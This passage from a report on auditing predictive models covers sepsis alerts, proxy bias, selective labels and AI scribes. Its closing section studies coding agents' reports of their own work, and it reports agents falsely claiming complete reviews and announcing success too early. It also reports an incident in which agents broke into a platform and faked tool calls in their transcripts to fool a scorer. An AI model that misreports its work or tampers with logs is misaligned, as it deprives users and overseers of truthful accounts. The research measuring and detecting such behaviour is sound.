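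Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the same log by patient and by prediction. The log covered 31,951 hospitalizations, 1,049 of them with sepsis, at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. The hospitals were running version 2 of the model without local tuning. The AUC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction. The share of alerts that were correct was 14.5% by patient, or about six false alerts for every true one, and 4% by prediction, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

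The researchers argue that counting by patient overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, a window that nobody can identify until the sepsis has happened. This excluded false alerts from earlier in those patients' stays. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay, but the median length of those stays was only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alert.

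But the size of the drop depends on the method. In the four-system study, judging each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours lowered the AUC only to between 0.75 and 0.85. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and averaged them. Patients were most likely to develop sepsis soon after arrival, but reflecting that pattern doesn't raise a model's AUC when patients are compared only at the same hour. This may explain some of the difference, and so may the lack of local tuning at Tufts.

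Whether to count patients or predictions depends on how the hospital uses the model. Counting patients suits a hospital that uses it to put patients on a watchlist, but a nurse who has to respond to every alert needs the count of predictions. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC by prediction fell to 0.53. Patients who develop sepsis often have early false alerts, and the mute then hides the later, useful alert. This AUC reflects both the model and the mute, so a hospital that plans to mute alerts should audit the model with the mute applied.

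### Alerts that change the outcome

An alert can also look wrong in the records because it led a doctor to prevent the event it predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. A doctor sees the warning and gives fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure never drops. The record then shows an alert with no event after it, just as it would for a false alarm.

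When doctors act on a model's flags, hospital records can make the model look much less accurate than it is. Suppose a hypothetical model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 30 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would fall ill, so the model finds 60% of the cases and 30% of its flags are correct. If doctors respond to the flags and prevent half of those 30 illnesses, the records show 15 cases among the flagged patients and 20 among the rest. The model then appears to find only 43% of the cases, and its share of correct flags appears to drop to 15%, although its predictions have not changed.

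*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, by Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), found this pattern in simulations based on a real hospital model. The measured AUC fell further when doctors treated flagged patients more often and when the treatment worked better. They warn that a hospital could abandon a model that was helping its patients.

Sepsis audits can also overstate a model's accuracy. The definition used in the four-system study requires that a doctor order a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, the patient may meet the definition, and the audit would then count a false alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, because version 2 was sending live alerts during the study. They found that sepsis rates had stayed in line with earlier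 years, which is reassuring but not conclusive, since the alerts could have prevented about as many cases as they added.

The simplest remedy is to run the model silently, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians, so the scores can't affect treatment. Tufts and Mass General Brigham both did this. A silent run works best before launch. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

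After launch, a hospital can withhold the model's alerts for randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy in that group. The hospital can also compare these patients with the rest to learn whether the alerts improve care, which it cannot learn by running the model silently. Ansari and colleagues object that once alerts are part of standard care, withholding them may put patients at risk.

A staggered introduction partly answers that objection. The hospital switches on the alerts ward by ward in a random order until every ward has them, and the wards still waiting serve as the comparison. The analysis has to account for changes over time, such as a bad flu season, and the comparison ends when the last ward gets the alerts.

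Ansari and colleagues propose a statistical correction for hospitals that can do none of these. It estimates how many illnesses the alerts prevented and adds them back. In the invented example, adding back the 15 prevented cases restores the correct 60% and 30%. A real hospital has to estimate that number from how well the treatment works and how much more often doctors now give it. The estimate fails if some unrecorded factor influences both who gets treated and who falls ill. So far the method has worked in simulations. It handles only one prediction per patient, so it is not yet suited to a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

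Many hospitals compare patients before and after a model's launch. Dutta and colleagues describe one such study of the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after the alerts began. They doubt the result because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and because staff who look harder for sepsis find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve.

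A model can be useful even when it is less accurate than its vendor reported. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared care before and after two emergency departments began using a vendor's sepsis model for children. The model's predictions were less accurate than the vendor had reported, but children with sepsis got their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner after the launch. Deaths within 30 days went from 45 of 741 patients (6.1%) to 52 of 1,114 (4.7%), a drop that could be due to chance. Each alert prompted clinicians to call a huddle about the child, so the faster treatment may owe as much to the huddles as to the model.

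## What if the record is a poor measure of what happened?

Researchers who audited Epic's sepsis model disagreed about how to define sepsis and when it began, but their records were about sepsis. Many auditors have only a record of something related to the outcome, or no record for some of the people affected.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

US hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex health needs. Many find these patients with commercial software that gives each patient a risk score. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward the patients with the top 3% of scores for extra help and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

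The manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Cost was a proxy, or recorded stand-in, for the need for care, which is harder to measure. The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who took cost as ground truth would have called the algorithm well calibrated for both groups.

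The researchers also used medical records to count the active chronic conditions of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, whom they grouped by score. If the score reflected need equally well for everyone, Black and white patients with the same score would be about equally sick. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8.

Diagnoses are an imperfect record too, because people who seldom see a doctor are less likely to be diagnosed, and the Black patients made fewer outpatient visits. But test results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

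The reason was that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and bias among doctors. Whatever the cause, an accurate prediction of cost would understate how sick Black patients were.

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They took a white patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

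The 46.5% comes from a simulation that used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) instead presents it as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The researchers who ran the simulation also trained new models on the hospital's data, and these give a better idea of what a different target could achieve. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% under a model that predicted total cost and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic conditions.

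The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined cost with health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the original model as "competently predicting the wrong thing" and argue that every audit should name and justify a system's proxies. An auditor can also check the score against a record the developer did not use, as the researchers did here.

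### One set of medical notes, several error rates

Sometimes no existing record contains the right answer, so a reviewer has to judge each output. An AI scribe, for example, listens to a medical consultation and drafts a note for the doctor to sign. A reviewer can compare the note with a transcript, but still has to decide which differences count as errors.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and got 565 notes. The consultations came from research recordings and scripts, so no real patients took part. The reviewers, mostly AI models, worked in four stages.

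1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors.
2. The same model dropped those it considered unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each checked every remaining item against the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject it if there was any defensible reason to do so.
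4. If the two disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided.

This left 618 errors in 177 of the notes (31.3%). Some were serious. Two of the scribes reported physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe wrote down an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

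The researchers then measured how much the 31.3% depended on their strictness. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, and told Claude Opus 5 to review them again more leniently, keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note went on file, even if it was minor. They also had each model's separate verdicts from the strict review, so they could compare four standards.

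| Standard of review | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the same model and notes, changing the instruction raised the error rate from 28% to 97%. GPT-5.5 also found errors in twice as many notes as Claude under the same strict instruction.

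Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which items had passed review. One, an author of the study, upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and the other, an outsider, upheld 12 of 12. But they also saw 13 items that the models had rated important and then rejected, and they judged all 13 to be real errors. The strict review may have thrown out many real errors, or the clinicians may tend to agree with whatever they are asked to check. The samples are too small to tell.

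The standard also affected the comparison between products. The strict review upheld a share of proposed errors 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient review, the share was only 1.2 times as high, and the two worst scribes changed places. A hospital therefore can't choose between scribes by comparing rates from separate audits unless the auditors used the same standard.

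Differences in standards may also explain why published audits disagree about the kinds of error scribes make. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors human reviewers found in several earlier audits, but 23.1% in this one. The strict models upheld 24.6% of proposed fabrications but 6.1% of proposed omissions, partly because they didn't count a fact as omitted if it appeared anywhere in the note, even in the wrong section. It is easy to check a transcript for an invented fact, but whether a missing fact belonged in the note is a matter of opinion.

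Fox and colleagues published their instructions and every verdict, so others can repeat the review under a standard they prefer. They did not include doctors' notes for comparison, which would have made the rates easier to interpret. They cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. The AI notes were worse by that standard, but a hospital that saw only the 31% would overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by switching to AI.

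### A rare event that often goes unrecorded

In one Latin American country, a government model scores 3.9 million children for their risk of serious harm. It combines 280 variables from sources such as the census, schools and criminal records. Each month, child welfare offices in pilot areas receive alerts about the children in the top 5%.

Eticas, an auditing organisation, examined the model in 2019 and 2020 for the ministry responsible, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) report its findings in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*. Like the health-cost algorithm, the model predicted a proxy, in this case entry into a protection programme that separates a child from their family. The auditors found that the developers had chosen this event because, out of five candidates, it was the one the model could predict best.

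Only about 3 in 1,000 children enter such a programme. The model's reported AUC was 0.94, but at the alert threshold it flagged 73% of the children who entered one. The table applies these rates to 100,000 children, assuming that exactly 5% set off an alert.

| | Separated from family | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

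An AUC of 0.94 means that, on average, 6% of the children who are not separated score higher than a child who is. Here, 6% of 99,700 is about 6,000 children, more than the 5,000 the list can hold. The model missed 81 of the 300 separations, and only 4.4% of its alerts were for children who were separated.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry that caseworkers will read the AUC as "94 percent accurate" and neglect children who have no alert. They recommend telling staff the 73% figure instead. That is an improvement, but staff would also need the 4.4% figure to know how much weight to give an alert.

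Both figures treat separation as the true record of serious harm, but many harmed children never enter the programme. It may be full, a judge may decide against it, or the agency may never hear of the case. Suppose 700 more of the 100,000 children suffered serious harm without being separated, and the model flagged only 20% of them, or 140, because it had learned from separations. It would then have flagged 359 of 1,000 harmed children, or 36%, and 7.2% of its alerts would have been right. An incomplete record can therefore make a model look better at finding harmed children than it is, and make its alerts look less reliable than they are.

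The auditors found other faults that did not depend on the choice of ground truth. The developers trained and tested the model without 16- and 17-year-olds or children who had no information about their parents, but the model still scored them. It also used 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers.

The auditors also compared predictions between groups. Children with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. Predicted risk rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, and the auditors concluded that the model worked in practice as a poverty detector. It rated children who were citizens as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, many of whom have no national identity number and so barely appear in the records. These comparisons can't show how much of each difference is error, because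 that would take a better record of which children came to harm.

Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The 2026 account leaves out the country's name for confidentiality, so outsiders can't check the findings or learn whether the government acted on them. They have some reason to want to check, because Eticas had publicly predicted before the audit that the model would act as a poverty detector. Galdon Clavell and Magaard assume that the model is still in use.

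### Outcomes that never happen

A survey might find some of the harmed children who never reached the agency. But when a lender refuses an applicant, there is no outcome to find, because there is no loan to repay. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes exist only for the cases that a decision allowed to go forward. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them.

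Suppose a lender wants to know how a new model would have performed on 1,000 old applications. The model would have approved 500 of them. The lender had approved 400 of those 500 and refused the other 100. Of the 400 borrowers, 24 defaulted, so an auditor who used only the known outcomes would report a default rate of 24 / 400, or 6%. But the lender presumably had reasons for its refusals. If the 100 refused applicants would have defaulted three times as often, there would have been 18 more defaults, and the model's true default rate would be 42 / 500, or 8.4%.

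The same gap in the data can distort comparisons between groups, because a lender has the least outcome data on the groups it refuses most often. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes measuring disparity only among accepted people as the naive approach.

One fix is to predict the missing outcomes from approved applicants with similar records. This works if the lender based its decisions only on information the auditor also has, which statisticians call "missing at random". Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, give an example where it fails. A loan officer turns down applicants with good scores because of court judgments over debts that aren't in the model's data. Predictions based on approved applicants with similar scores would then understate the risk of lending to the people the officer refused. Lenders and judges often know things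 that aren't in the data. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions nobody can verify.

Even when the data contain everything the lender knew, the lender must also have approved at least some applicants of every kind. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a single estimate only when both conditions hold. When the judge or lender knew more than the data contain, it gives only a range.

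### Approving a few applicants at random

The most direct remedy is to create the missing outcomes. The lender approves a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and waits to see who repays. The choice must be truly random, and the sampled applicants must resemble those the model will score in future.

Kreditech, a German company that made small consumer loans, lent to 1,967 customers without scoring them first. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), these customers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those it had accepted in the usual way. Kreditech normally accepted about 69% of applicants. If it would have accepted the same share of these customers, the ones it would have refused must have defaulted about 3.2 times as often as the ones it would have accepted, since 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 3.2 is about 1.7.

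Kozodoi and colleagues also had a sample of randomly approved loans, which is rare in this field. They used it to check methods that other researchers had mostly tested on accepted customers, and found that such tests gave misleading results. They estimate that a lender could raise its profit by about 8% by setting its approval rate with an evaluation that corrects for the missing outcomes.

Random approval costs money, because many of the extra borrowers will default, and a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the lender in the example randomly approves 50 of the applicants whom the new model would accept and the old system would refuse. If 9 of them default, the rate is 18%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 29%. That would put the new model's overall default rate somewhere between 6% and 11%. The method is also hard to justify where a wrong approval can hurt other people,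 so few courts would release defendants at random to test an algorithm.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts do have another source of variation, because some judges release many more defendants than others. Suppose a court assigns cases roughly at random, so that all its judges see similar defendants. One judge releases 60% of defendants, and 20% of those released miss a hearing or are arrested again. This misconduct rate is 23% for a judge who releases 70% and 26% for one who releases 80%, so it rises 3 points for every 10-point increase in the release rate. If that trend continues, a judge who released everyone would see a rate of about 32%, which is the rate for all defendants, including those whom real judges detain.

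In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used this method to test a release algorithm they had built, using 595,186 New York City cases heard by 268 judges. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the algorithm recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. The gap would have been 1.2 points smaller if they had looked only at defendants whom judges released.

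The missing outcomes made little difference in this case. New York judges released 73% of defendants, so the researchers already knew most of the outcomes. The correction could matter much more for a lender that turns down most applicants.

The method assumes that cases are assigned to judges almost at random. Arnold and colleagues checked this for New York, after allowing for differences between courts and over time. The method also assumes that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges, which is safer if some judges release nearly everyone. It can't correct for a poor measure of misconduct, such as rearrest as a stand-in for crime.

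### Reporting a range

An auditor who can use neither method can still calculate the best and worst cases. In the lending example, between 0 and 100 of the refused applicants would have defaulted, so the new model's default rate is between 24 / 500 and 124 / 500, or 4.8% to 24.8%. This range requires no assumption about the refused applicants, but it is too wide to be very useful.

Under the modest assumption that the refused applicants would have defaulted at least as often as the approved ones, but no more than five times as often, they would add between 6 and 30 defaults. This narrows the range to between 6% and 10.8%.

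*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) generalizes this approach. The auditor sets a limit on how much the outcome can differ between refused and approved people with the same recorded characteristics. The method then gives the highest and lowest error rates consistent with that limit. The lender's data can't show whether the limit is right, so the auditor has to justify it with other evidence, such as whether the refused applicants defaulted on other credit.

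They tried the method on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. When they ignored the missing outcomes, the credit score appeared more accurate for people with higher incomes. They then calculated how different the refused applicants would have to be for that gap to disappear, which they call the breakdown level. Readers can judge whether a difference of that size is plausible.

The invented lender could do the same. Suppose it has promised its investors a default rate of no more than 10%, or 50 defaults among the 500 loans. It already knows of 24 defaults, so it would break the promise with the new model only if more than 26 of the 100 refused applicants defaulted, which is more than 4.3 times the rate among approved applicants. In Kreditech's sample the ratio was about 3.2, so if the two lenders' applicants were alike, the invented lender would probably keep its promise.

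## Can an AI agent's report of its own work be relied on?

Software usually records everything an AI agent does, whereas a lender has no record of what its refused applicants would have done. But the agent's record is too long to read, so users rely on the agent's own summary.

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which are language models with tools to read files, edit code and run commands. A developer might ask an agent to fix a bug, and it may take dozens of steps on its own before writing a final message about what it did.

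### Plan, log and report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records of an agent's work. The plan is the steps the agent announces in advance. The log lists the agent's tool calls, meaning every file it opened and every command it ran. The report is the agent's final message to the user.

The model writes the plan and the report, but the software around it, called the scaffold, writes the log. When the model outputs a request to open a file, the scaffold carries out the request and records it. An auditor can therefore check the report against the log. If the model wrote that all tests passed, the log should contain a command that ran them.

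The log is a good record for checking what the agent did, but not always for checking whether the work succeeded. A program can pass its tests and still fail for the person using it.

### OverclaimBench

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a test that compares AI agents' reports of their work with logs of what they did (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). They gave twelve AI models five review tasks, each covering between 100 and 519 files. In one task the agent had to vet 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off, and in another it had to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. The researchers asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to cheat.

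The tasks were long but feasible. The largest set of files filled 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the eight proprietary models. There were 1,140 runs in total. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks that involved code.

A program decided whether an agent had opened a file by searching the log for lines of text that appeared only in that file. The file counted as "touched" if even one such line had reached the model. This test is lenient, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read fewer than half of the lines.

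Even so, 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%) left at least one file untouched. An AI judge then classified the reports from those runs: 409 (52.8%) falsely claimed a complete review, 213 (27.5%) did not mention the gap, and 152 (19.6%) disclosed it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together, these groups account for 80.4% of the incomplete runs and 55% of all runs.

The table shows six of the twelve models. The last three columns are shares of each model's incomplete runs.

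| Model | Incomplete runs | Falsely claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Disclosed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |

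The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. It was about three quarters for both Grok-4.6 and Claude Fable 5, although Grok-4.6 did much better when only false claims were counted.

In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 wrote in one report that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named the largest group of unread proofs as the main gap.

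These rates cannot be assumed to hold for agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks by testing them mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it, although Claude Opus 5 still had the lowest misleading share.

They also tested whether splitting up the work helps. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, they either required the agent to hand parts of the review to subagents (copies that work on a piece of the task and report back) or forbade it. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 out of 600 without subagents to 195 out of 600 with them, but the share of those reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The total number of misleading reports still fell, from 276 to 183, but when a review was incomplete, the report was less likely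 to disclose it.

### Missed defects

An agent can skip files and still find everything important. To see whether the skipped files mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off, and counted how many each report missed.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Falsely claimed a full review | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
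| Did not mention the gap | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Disclosed the gap | 367 of 478 (77%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. The false claim did not cause the misses, but it matters because it gives the user no reason to look further.

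The runs that disclosed the gap missed the most defects, partly because disclosure was more common in the proof review, where defects were especially hard to spot. The same mix of easy and hard tasks may affect the 1.8 figure, so it is only a rough measure of the difference.

### What reports leave out in everyday use

OverclaimBench used artificial tasks, but SWE-chat is a public collection of real work sessions from developers who agreed to publish their conversations with coding agents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 of these sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls. In the 5,115 sessions with both a usable report and a log, the agent mentioned an average of 9.4% of its actions in its report.

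That figure is mostly a result of how short the reports are compared with the sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of the actions. A report that covered everything would be as long as the log, and few developers want to read about every file the agent opened.

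An omission is misleading when the reader needs the missing information to decide what to do next. In OverclaimBench, the user had asked about the scope of the review, so a report that didn't mention the unopened files left out part of the answer. The one-in-eleven figure doesn't separate such omissions from harmless ones.

The plan can't safely replace the log either. Agents skipped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Among the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. A developer who compared only the plan and the report could therefore find a match even though the agent had done something else. This result is tentative because the researchers reduced every step to one of six types, such as reading or writing, and most reports contained only a few claims.

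### False and unsupported claims in everyday use

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate of how often real reports contain false or unsupported claims. One researcher checked 435 reports from SWE-chat against the logs, and another verified the results. They found that 162 of the reports (37%, with a 95% interval from about 33% to 42%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support.

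Yang and colleagues also studied 339 other claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, to find out what kinds of claim go wrong. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests successfully and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the developer's request was still unfinished. Another reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check, but it had checked the previous version.

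In both examples the log contained a real success, but it did not prove what the report claimed. An auditor who searched only for a passing test would have accepted the first report. The auditor also has to check that the evidence comes from the right version, place and conditions.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at a larger set of 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. They used an AI model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by announcing success too early.

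This is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often reports are wrong. Developers can object only to errors they notice, and some fix the problem without mentioning it. Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. But the overall rate of episodes was falling, so misreporting may not have become more common. More of the later sessions also took place in command-line tools, where misreporting was a larger share of the complaints. When the researchers analysed command-line and code-editor sessions separately, the increase in misreporting's share was not statistically significant in either.

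The three studies overlap because they all use SWE-chat, and they mostly cover early adopters working on public projects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced 83% of the SWE-chat sessions, so the results may not apply to other agents.

Agents' reports seem safer to believe when they admit incomplete work or failure than when they claim success. *AgentSWE* (2026) examined reports by agents tasked with building or improving other agents. The logs contradicted nine of the reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. In another 21 reports, the agent acknowledged that the work was partly finished or had failed, and the logs contradicted none of these. The sample is small, but it suggests that auditors with limited time should check claims of success first.

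### AI judges as audit instruments

A long session can produce a log of thousands of lines, so researchers often use another AI model to compare the log with the agent's report. Any errors the second model makes become errors in the audit.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used simple rules to match claims with actions where they could, and an AI judge for the rest. To test the judge, a person who couldn't see its verdicts decided whether the log supported 99 of the claims it had judged.

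| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The judge accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the person found unsupported. In one unsupported case, an agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the text of the test files without running them. The judge found 33 unsupported claims in the sample, compared with the person's 63, so an audit that relied on the judge would have reported about half the rate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the judge's estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported. This problem affects their one-in-eleven figure less, because a lenient judge could only have made the reports look more complete than they were.

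Newer judges can do much better. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the reports and logs from their own sample and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They then built FaithDetector, a tool that guides the same model through the kinds of error they had found. The following counts, calculated from their published rates, cover 2,356 claims, 484 of which the researchers had judged unfaithful.

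| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Sound claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, simple question | 289 of 484 (60%) | 78 of 1,872 (4%) |
| FaithDetector | 421 of 484 (87%) | 42 of 1,872 (2%) |

FaithDetector flagged 463 claims, close to the true 484, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. Its estimate of the overall rate was therefore good, even though some of its individual verdicts were wrong. Yang and colleagues caution that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector's verdicts, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

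Some disagreements come from the standard rather than the judge, as with the reviews of AI scribes. In one session, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never checked that the file was there.

OverclaimBench depends less on its judge, because a program determined which files the agent had touched and the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, only classified what the report said about them. Smyth and colleagues had it classify each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. The judge is consistent, but it could still make the same mistake every time. It also belongs to the same family as three of the tested models, and AI judges are known to favour their own family's output. Comparing its verdicts with those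 of humans or of a judge from another company would make the ranking of models more convincing.

### What a trustworthy log needs

All these checks assume that the log is accurate, which it may not be. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The agents tried out ways to tamper with their transcripts, which they expected the scorer to read. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

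The first requirement is therefore that the agent cannot write or alter its own log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre at the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves. The software should also make each entry when the event happens. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns against reconstructing the record only after the work is finished, and lists what an entry should contain:

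- which agent acted, and which person authorised it
- what data it used, and how sensitive they were
- what it did, and whether the rules allowed it
- a time stamp that reveals later changes

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends keeping the agent's reasoning as well, including the plans it rejected. The reasoning can help explain a mistake, but the agent writes it, so an auditor should treat it as part of the self-report.

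A hash chain is a common way to protect a log. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who later changes an entry breaks the chain. But a hash chain protects only what is in the log, so it stays intact if the agent sends an email and nothing records it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) therefore treats completeness as a separate requirement, which an auditor can test only against a second record that the agent doesn't write. In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The auditor checks this claim for emails with attachments sent in March, using the agent's log, a server's list of approvals, and the mail system's list of deliveries.

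For the first email, all three records show the same recipient and attachment. The second email was confirmed in the agent's chat window, but the server has no approval for it. The firm's policy requires an approval on the server that names the recipient and the attachment, so a click in the chat window is not enough. If the server's list of approvals is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. The server's records for the hour of the third email are lost, so the auditor cannot tell whether anyone approved it.

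An agent's claim that it sent no email without approval is harder to confirm than to disprove. The auditor would have to show that the mail system recorded every email the agent sent and that someone had approved each one. Even then, the auditor could not tell from the records whether the person who approved an email understood what they were approving.

A drawback of complete logs is that they can contain personal data and company secrets. *Authorization Architectures* suggests encrypting sensitive fields and limiting who may read them and for what purpose, but notes that the details still need work. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 at the earliest. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

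### Why pass-or-fail scores need logs

Most benchmarks for agents ignore both the agent's report and its logs, and record only whether it passed or failed each task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that such scores can't be trusted unless somebody also examines the logs. An agent may pass because it found the answer online, or fail because a tool was broken. It may also reach the right result in a dangerous way.

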